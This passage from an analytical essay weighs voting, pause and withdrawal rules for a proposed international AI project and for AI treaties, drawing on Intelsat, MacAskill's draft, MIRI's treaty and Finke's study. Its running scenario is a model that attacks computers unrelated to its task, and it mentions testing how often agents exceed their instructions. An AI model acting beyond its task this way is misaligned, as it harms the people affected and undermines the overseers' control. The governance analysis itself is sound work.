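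The result depends on Tan's assumption that if one country waits, its rival deploys, so waiting brings no safety. In a pause that holds, waiting brings safety, and the possible catastrophe affects the decision again. If waiting is worth zero, the tenth government in the example should deploy only above 37.5. Tan gives the same formula for a nuclear standoff, in which holding back preserves the peace. The model therefore gives little reason to think a member would leave a working pause, but good reason to think the pause might collapse after a member left, because each side would then expect the other to deploy.

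A government has more reason to race if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If it thinks its own system has an 85 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 percent chance, it gains an extra 5 in the example by deploying first, because it believes it is reducing the danger to everyone. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium. It lowers the smallest prize that would make the government race from 11.8 to 5.9. The premium grows with *D*, so a government that fears catastrophe more has more reason to hurry. The tenth government and the other nine could all reason this way about one another.

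Tan proposes two remedies. The first is to share the prize. In the first example, guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of the value raises both thresholds to 62.5 and eliminates the suicide region. A joint project could write such a guarantee into its charter, although a government that had already left might not believe it. The second is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for twice the value of *D*. Tan accepts that nobody could collect after an extinction, but expects the prospect of liability to deter governments beforehand.

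### Why the project might still be the greater danger

The project has the most capable models, the most chips and the most copies running at once. A program that starts behind adds little danger until it nears the project's level, as Fudenberg and Koh's race model implies. If the departing government lost control of a swarm of agents, the swarm would also have fewer chips to run on.

How much this helps depends on who leaves. In the earlier example, a pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 2 percent. Suppose a government that leaves adds 20 percentage points to that chance if it reaches the project's level before the others resume. The government that hosts most of the chips would almost certainly get that far, so the majority should pause only if its chance of leaving is at most 40 percent. If the funder has only a one-in-ten chance of getting that far, its exit adds 2 points,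 less than the 8 the pause removes, so the majority should pause even if the funder is sure to leave.

During a six-month pause, the project itself is probably more dangerous than a dissenting member that leaves, unless that member has a very large data center or a copy of the weights. If the pause lasts two years, even the funder could catch up. A government that leaves to avoid losing six months of training may also still be running a separate program five years later, and the project would then have to account for one more competitor each time it considered a pause.

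### What governments could measure before they vote

The most useful measurement would be the size of the smallest model that still shows the alarming behavior. The project could repeat the test that the model failed on its older models and on smaller ones trained with current methods. If only the largest models attack other computers, a member with 10,000 chips poses little danger for some time. If models trained with 10^25 operations also do it, almost any departing government could soon build a model that does.

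Members also need to know how many chips each of the others has. Outside estimates are rough. The high estimate for Horinger is almost four times the low one, and the range for smuggled chips is even wider. Inspectors could count the chips directly while every government is still a member.

Nobody knows how much of a frontier program a few dozen returning scientists could rebuild. The project could find out by giving such a group 10,000 chips and no documents, asking it to reproduce an old model, and timing the attempt. Davidson wants AI companies to publish data on their algorithmic progress, which would help show how much of this knowledge is useful on a small cluster.

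Measuring the project's lead is harder. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on loss, and Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems, so two programs with the same loss could differ greatly in ability. Developers could also manipulate loss. Larsen and colleagues point out that a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite loss. Tests of ability are another option, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

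Finally, governments could test whether a national program is more careless than a joint one. Several members would probably have their own laboratories while they were in the project. Evaluators could give the same tests to those laboratories' models and the project's, and compare how often agents exceed their instructions and how quickly staff notice. The evaluators would need the right to show their evidence to every member, because a government considering leaving would have the same reason as Anthropic to redact it.

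## Voting and exit rules in proposals for AI projects and treaties

A charter can settle where the chips are, who holds the weights and when a member may lawfully leave. Proposals for governing advanced AI differ greatly on these points. They mostly focus on how governments might start cooperating, so they often leave unclear who could order a pause, who could block one and what a departing member would keep.

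An early proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023), called for a single international facility that would develop advanced AI while its members banned training runs above 10^24 operations everywhere else. The consortium would move to more capable models only after proving its existing ones safe. Without that proof it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough, so a pause would need no vote. But the paper has no voting rule, no withdrawal clause, and no provision for who would judge the proof. Member governments that disagreed about a pause could still disagree about whether the proof was good enough.

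The paper gives more detail on what a departing member could take with it. The facility would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, so most members would have none of its chips on their territory. Its scientists would sign secrecy agreements, with prison as a possible penalty for breaking them, and clauses forbidding them to work on similar projects afterwards. These clauses might stop a scientist from joining a private company, but they would do little to stop one from joining a restarted national program, because that country's own courts would have to enforce them. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address political feasibility, and later proposals have had to fill in much of what they omitted.

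### Who could pause MacAskill's project

The most detailed design for a joint AI project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill that includes a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill describes the proposal as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" and does not plan to develop it further. In a footnote to the newsletter version, *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable. The specifics are still useful because they show how much can depend on a few lines about voting.

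The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be based on shares in the project. The United States would get 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would get 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, including those outside the project that refrain from frontier training. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would not get votes.

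Most decisions would require a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would require two thirds of the votes. The draft treaty lists these as the choice of company to build the AI, limits on the values it is trained to follow, deployment, release of the weights, enforcement and amendments. Pausing training is not on the list, so a simple majority seems to be enough for it. The United States could then order or refuse a pause whatever the other members wanted, and would not need to threaten exit to get its way.

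The other members would have more control over deployment. Releasing a model is a major decision, so the United States would need almost 15 percentage points of support from others, who could keep a worrying model out of use by withholding that support. The note's summary also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, so any four of the nine could block a release. The draft treaty omits this condition.

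Member governments could also try to agree in advance on when to pause. The draft requires a responsible scaling policy, which commits a developer to safety measures, or to a halt, when its models reach certain levels of ability. Members would have to approve the policy by two thirds of the votes. If it required training to stop whenever models attack computers unrelated to their task, the pause in the ten-government scenario would begin automatically. However, the draft does not specify whether suspending the policy would also take two thirds. If a simple majority were enough, the United States could cancel the pause immediately.

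Company shares could also weaken the two-thirds rule. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares were not counted, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes. The American share of the votes would be 52/77, or about 67.5 percent, just over two thirds.

| Equity that carries votes | American share of the votes | Could the United States make major decisions alone? |
|---|---|---|
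| All of it | 52% | No |
| All except 23% sold to companies | 67.5% | Yes, unless founders must also agree |
| All except the 23% and the 10% for countries in good standing | 77.6% | Yes, unless founders must also agree |

These figures depend on assumptions that the draft neither confirms nor rules out. The draft gives companies no votes, but does not say whether the two thirds is a share of all equity or only of the equity that votes. It is also unclear whether countries outside the project could vote with their part of the reserved 10 percent. In the middle row, a country that bought slightly more than 1 percent of the equity would keep the United States below two thirds. In the bottom row, the United States would reach two thirds once companies held 12 percent. The missing sentence about founders matters because it would prevent the United States from deciding alone however the shares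 were counted.

Enforcement is another major decision, and the draft does not bar an accused member from voting on its own case. With 52 percent of the vote, the United States could block any penalty against itself.

### How Intelsat treated members that left

MacAskill modeled the project on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to build and run a global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, argues that Intelsat gave the United States primary control and its allies real influence. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent.

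The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) required more than a majority for fourteen kinds of decision, which needed the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5 points. For some of these, including certain budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 extra points if members had not decided within sixty days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 points, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it forever.

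An AI project could copy this falling threshold, but the effect would depend on what members were voting on. If the threshold applied to votes to approve larger training runs, a cautious minority could impose a sixty-day pause but would then need more support to extend it. If it applied to votes to stop training, the majority could pause more easily after sixty days, but training would continue until then.

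In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. Before joining, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they realized that their technology was not good enough and negotiated the best terms they could. The first agreement was temporary, and they got better terms in the permanent one that replaced it in 1973, which capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent. MacAskill's draft has a similar provision, under which members would negotiate permanent arrangements within five years of building artificial general intelligence, or by 2045 if that came sooner. A member unhappy with its share of the votes would have some reason to wait for those talks, though a dispute over a pause might come years before them.

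Intelsat's members could leave on three months' notice, but they still had to pay their share of contracts the organization had already signed. A government also lost its votes and its seat as soon as its notice arrived, according to *Article XVI*, a copy of the permanent agreement's withdrawal rules from Japan's space agency, JAXA. In the postal dispute, by contrast, the United States remained a full member for almost a year after giving notice and used that time to bargain. Under Intelsat's rule, the tenth government in the scenario could not give notice on the day of the vote and then help decide when training should resume. Giving notice would require a greater sacrifice and so be a more believable signal, but the government would also find it harder to change its mind.

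Intelsat's assembly could also treat a member that had broken its obligations as having withdrawn, effective the day of its decision. A similar rule would let an AI project respond to a member that gradually stopped complying, though the response would be severe.

A government that left Intelsat could not take a satellite with it. Under the operating agreement, which the Cypriot legal database CyLaw reproduces, the organization owned the satellites and each investor had a financial interest in proportion to its share. Under MacAskill's draft, the AI project would similarly own its models and other intellectual property. But Intelsat's most valuable property was in orbit, where no member could seize it, while half of the AI project's computing power would be on American territory and the rest in other founding countries.

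### Splitting the weights and sharing the off switch

Ownership on paper would not stop a government from seizing a data center, so MacAskill adds two technical barriers. One is to encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody can read them unless two thirds of the founders agree. He suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, which divides a secret such as an encryption key into pieces.

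Suppose, for example, that the secret is 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The project chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each member one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two members can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. A member with only one point learns nothing about the secret, since lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. To require six members out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

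A founder that left with its piece of the key could not unlock the model alone, and the other eight still could. The project could lose up to three founders this way. If a fourth left before the others had divided the key again, the remaining five could not unlock the model.

The method protects a stored model much better than one in use. Chips need access to the weights to train or run a model, and whoever controls the building might be able to copy the weights then. A pause would help because the project could lock up the model that had caused alarm. But researchers would still need to run it to find out why it had attacked other computers, and they could do that most safely in a country that was unlikely to leave.

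The other barrier is kill switches in the data centers, accessible to the leaders of all founding members. MacAskill wants them mainly to prevent the United States from taking over the data centers once the project has built artificial general intelligence. The note does not specify whether one founder could use them alone. If one could, New Zealand could stop all training even if everyone else objected, and the voting rules on pauses would be almost irrelevant. If all nine had to act together, the switches would be useless against any founder, because that founder could refuse.

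MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches. He offers a milder version, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own at any time. If the United States left and seized the data centers on its soil, Japan could destroy its chips there, but the United States would still have its own. Because the damage would be permanent, no government would use this power for a six-month pause.

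The draft says little about what else a departing member would lose. The member would give up its votes, its share of profits as an investor and its right to buy frontier chips. But it would apparently still qualify as a country in good standing if it launched no cyberattacks and trained nothing above 10^27 operations without permission. Countries in good standing get access to the project's models, a smaller share of the profits and freedom to trade in AI products. A member would therefore face the heaviest penalty, exclusion from that trade, for restarting frontier training and not for leaving.

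That limit is very high for this purpose. According to figures Anthropic disclosed in December 2026, most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a tenth of the limit. The tenth government could therefore build a similar model at home without permission and without leaving the project. The project could lower the limit, and would probably need to before it could enforce a pause.

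### Leaving a treaty that has no exit clause

Intelsat's agreements had an exit clause, but MacAskill's draft does not. Without one, members would not necessarily be bound forever or free to leave whenever they liked. Finke (2026) quotes the relevant rules from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements might end.

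Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a member to leave either as the treaty provides or with the consent of every other member. If a treaty has no provision on leaving, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A government that relies on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice, which would outlast a six-month pause.

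Both sides could cite Intelsat as evidence of what the founders intended. The tenth government could say that the founders copied an organization that members were free to leave. The other nine could reply that the founders knew about Intelsat's exit clause and chose to omit it. A few words about withdrawal in the charter would prevent this dispute, which might otherwise last longer than the pause.

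Article 62 lets a government leave over a fundamental change of circumstances only if the change was unforeseen, the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and the change radically transforms what it still has to do. Finke thinks the condition might be met if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. A vote to pause would be a much weaker ground. If the charter lets members pause, they have plainly foreseen that they might do so, and they would expect an alarming test result to lead to a pause.

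The Convention's most important gap is that the United States has never ratified it, though the US government accepts many of its rules as customary international law.

### A treaty that makes a departing member give up its chips

The strictest exit terms are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of how governments could prohibit superintelligence. Members would stop training runs above 10^24 operations, put all but the smallest groups of AI chips under monitoring and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. They would not build AI together.

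The treaty would itself be a pause, so the main voting question is who could end it. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and other countries could join the council later. The limits stay in force until the council agrees to change them, so a member that wanted to resume training could not use its veto to lift them, but it could block tighter ones. The draft cites an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the limit two years from now would match one that takes nine times as much computation today. The research restrictions are meant to slow this progress, but if they failed, a member could develop considerably more capable AI by vetoing a lower limit.

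If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General of the treaty's technical body could change the training limits for up to thirty days without waiting for the council. The change would then lapse unless the council approved it. In a joint AI project, a similar power would let a technical director stop training on the day of an alarming test, before any government could threaten to leave. The members would then have a month to negotiate while training was stopped. If extending the halt took only a majority vote, a lone dissenting government could not block the extension.

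The consensus rule would also protect the two strongest members from each other. The council needs consensus to inspect a suspicious site or formally find that a member has violated the treaty, and the draft does not bar the accused government from taking part. China could apparently veto an inspection on its own territory. Each side would therefore have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and its right to act alone.

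Under Article XV, a member may leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests and it gives twelve months' notice. The "extraordinary events" wording is common in arms treaties. During the notice period, the member must help the others confirm that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also send all its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips to a place the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. A member could therefore leave lawfully only by giving up hardware it would need to restart a national program.

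A government that left the treaty would still face the threat of force. Article XII allows any member to take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that a government, treaty member or not, is working toward superintelligence. The member would normally start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It could then sabotage the program with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. The other members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

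The draft says that precedents for the requirement to surrender equipment could not readily be found. It says the treaty needs barriers to leaving, partly because one departure could encourage others, but concedes that "in practice, this is challenging." Its example is North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. In a later essay, MIRI calls North Korea and Iran good examples of how the world can deal with such countries. That seems too optimistic about North Korea, where the penalties failed.

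The authors therefore list stronger barriers that members could add:

- The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centers.
- Manufacturers could build locks into new chips so that they work only while several governments keep renewing their licenses.
- Members could move important data centers to third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner left.

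All three have an advantage over Article XV because they would not need the departing government's cooperation when it was least willing to give it. But they would also give each member a way to coerce the others. A government whose hospitals and banks ran on licensed chips would have to trust its partners not to withhold a license during a trade dispute. Relying on a third country would shift some of the power to that country, which might have its own views on the pause.

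### Why Finke recommends four months' notice

Finke recommends a much easier exit from a proposed agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit the computation used in training. The proposal assumes that a few countries outside the agreement are well behind but could still develop frontier AI. The limits would last five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing them. During the five years, a member could leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. If members had not agreed on conditions by the end, they could extend the limits by two years or end the agreement.

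The four-month notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data center. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and started building, the members should be free to train again before it could overtake them. Companies' fastest current plans for a very large data center allow 12 months, but the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about 4 months. A member with a 12-month notice period could still be waiting when the outsider's first model was ready. Finke adds that the right period would change if builders became faster, or if members could reliably predict or prevent an outsider's expansion.

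A four-month notice period falls at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites, so most of those agreements have longer notice periods. The table compares several agreements and proposals, assuming that a government gives notice on the day its partners vote for a six-month pause.

| Agreement or proposal | Notice period | Part of the pause left when exit takes effect |
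|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | 3 months | 3 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | 3 months |
| Finke's recommendation | 4 months | 2 months |
| START, the 1991 US–Soviet nuclear arms treaty | 6 months | None |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 12 months, after three years in force | None |
| MIRI's draft | 12 months | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years, after a minimum term | None |

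Finke's reasoning is sound when the danger is an outsider that catches up while the members hold back. It applies less well to a joint AI project in which the danger is the departing member. With a data center like Huawei's at Horinger, the tenth government could leave after four months and train a model with 10^26 operations in five weeks, before the pause ended and without breaking the agreement. It could also prepare the data and rehearse the run during the notice period.

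Finke includes a right to withdraw mainly because a country outside the agreement might develop frontier AI. If no outside country had a realistic chance of doing so, Finke would omit the right. Members could no longer argue that they had to leave to avoid falling behind an unrestrained rival, and the clause would mostly create trouble. The United States used a withdrawal clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many governments still dispute whether North Korea validly left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

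Finke also cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the great powers' warships, as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause. But members could end the treaty after its minimum term, and Japan did so after several members had broken its rules or their spirit. The treaty is therefore better evidence for a fixed period in which nobody may leave than for a permanent ban on leaving.

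### Whether leaving should be hard or easy

Members will probably accept a longer pause if leaving the treaty is harder. But a government that finds it too hard to leave lawfully can stay in the treaty and openly break it, or announce that it has left and keep its chips anyway. Finke expects violations to become more likely when an agreement leaves its members too little sovereignty, especially if the other members cannot shut down a violator's chips.

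In the earlier example, the tenth government values membership at 6, loses 1 for each month of pause and accepts a pause of at most six months. If the charter required a departing member to hand over its chips, the government could no longer gain from the others' restraint by leaving, and its other losses from leaving would rise from 3 to, say, 8. It would then accept a pause of up to fourteen months, if lawful exit were its only alternative.

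But if it breaks the charter and keeps its chips, it still gains 0.5 a month. Suppose that this costs it its membership and brings sanctions worth 4. It will then comply only while

*m* + *m*/2 ≤ 6 + 4,

where *m* is the length of the pause in months. The limit is a little under seven months. The strict exit clause has added less than one month to the pause, because the government will use whichever way out is cheapest. To make it accept all fourteen months, the others would need to threaten sanctions worth 15, almost four times as much, and convince it that they would impose them.

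The same clause affects who joins. Suppose a government expects membership to be worth 6 if it stays, but sees a one-in-four chance that it will have to leave. If it would lose 3 by leaving, membership is worth 3.75 on average, and if it would lose 8, membership is still worth 2.5. If the loss would exceed 18, the government does better by staying out. Governments with the most chips would lose the most by surrendering them, so a strict exit clause is most likely to discourage the members whose participation matters most. Governments that expect to be outvoted especially want a way out, which is why exit clauses are more common in organizations that decide by majority.

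MIRI's proposed coalition would deny chips to outsiders and could sabotage their dangerous projects, so a small country could not escape these restrictions by refusing to join. Members would get supervised access to the coalition's computing power, and poorer ones would get help with their costs. These incentives could work once the United States and China had both joined, but they do not explain why those two would accept such terms from each other, since nobody could impose them on either country. MIRI expects both to be badly frightened of superintelligence by the time they join. A government frightened enough to sign would also be less likely to want to leave, so the exit terms would matter mostly if it changed its mind, perhaps after an election.

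A joint AI project could let members leave easily but make it hard for them to resume training on their own. Members could withdraw on a few months' notice. They would lose their votes at once, as in Intelsat, and would be paid for their share of the project in money rather than in weights or chips. To leave a departing government with little to train on, the founders would have to put the largest data centers in countries that were unlikely to oppose a pause, and agree on the licenses and kill switches before any dispute began. A government whose main reason for taking part was to host a data center might not join on those terms.

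The charter could also provide that no withdrawal takes effect during a pause. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar rule. It normally lets members leave on 12 months' notice, but according to Finke, a member that is fighting a war when the notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. An AI project would need to limit the delay, perhaps to a year, or the majority could keep a member in by repeatedly extending the pause. A government worried about a permanent halt, as the whaling countries might have been in 1982, would then know when it could next lawfully leave.
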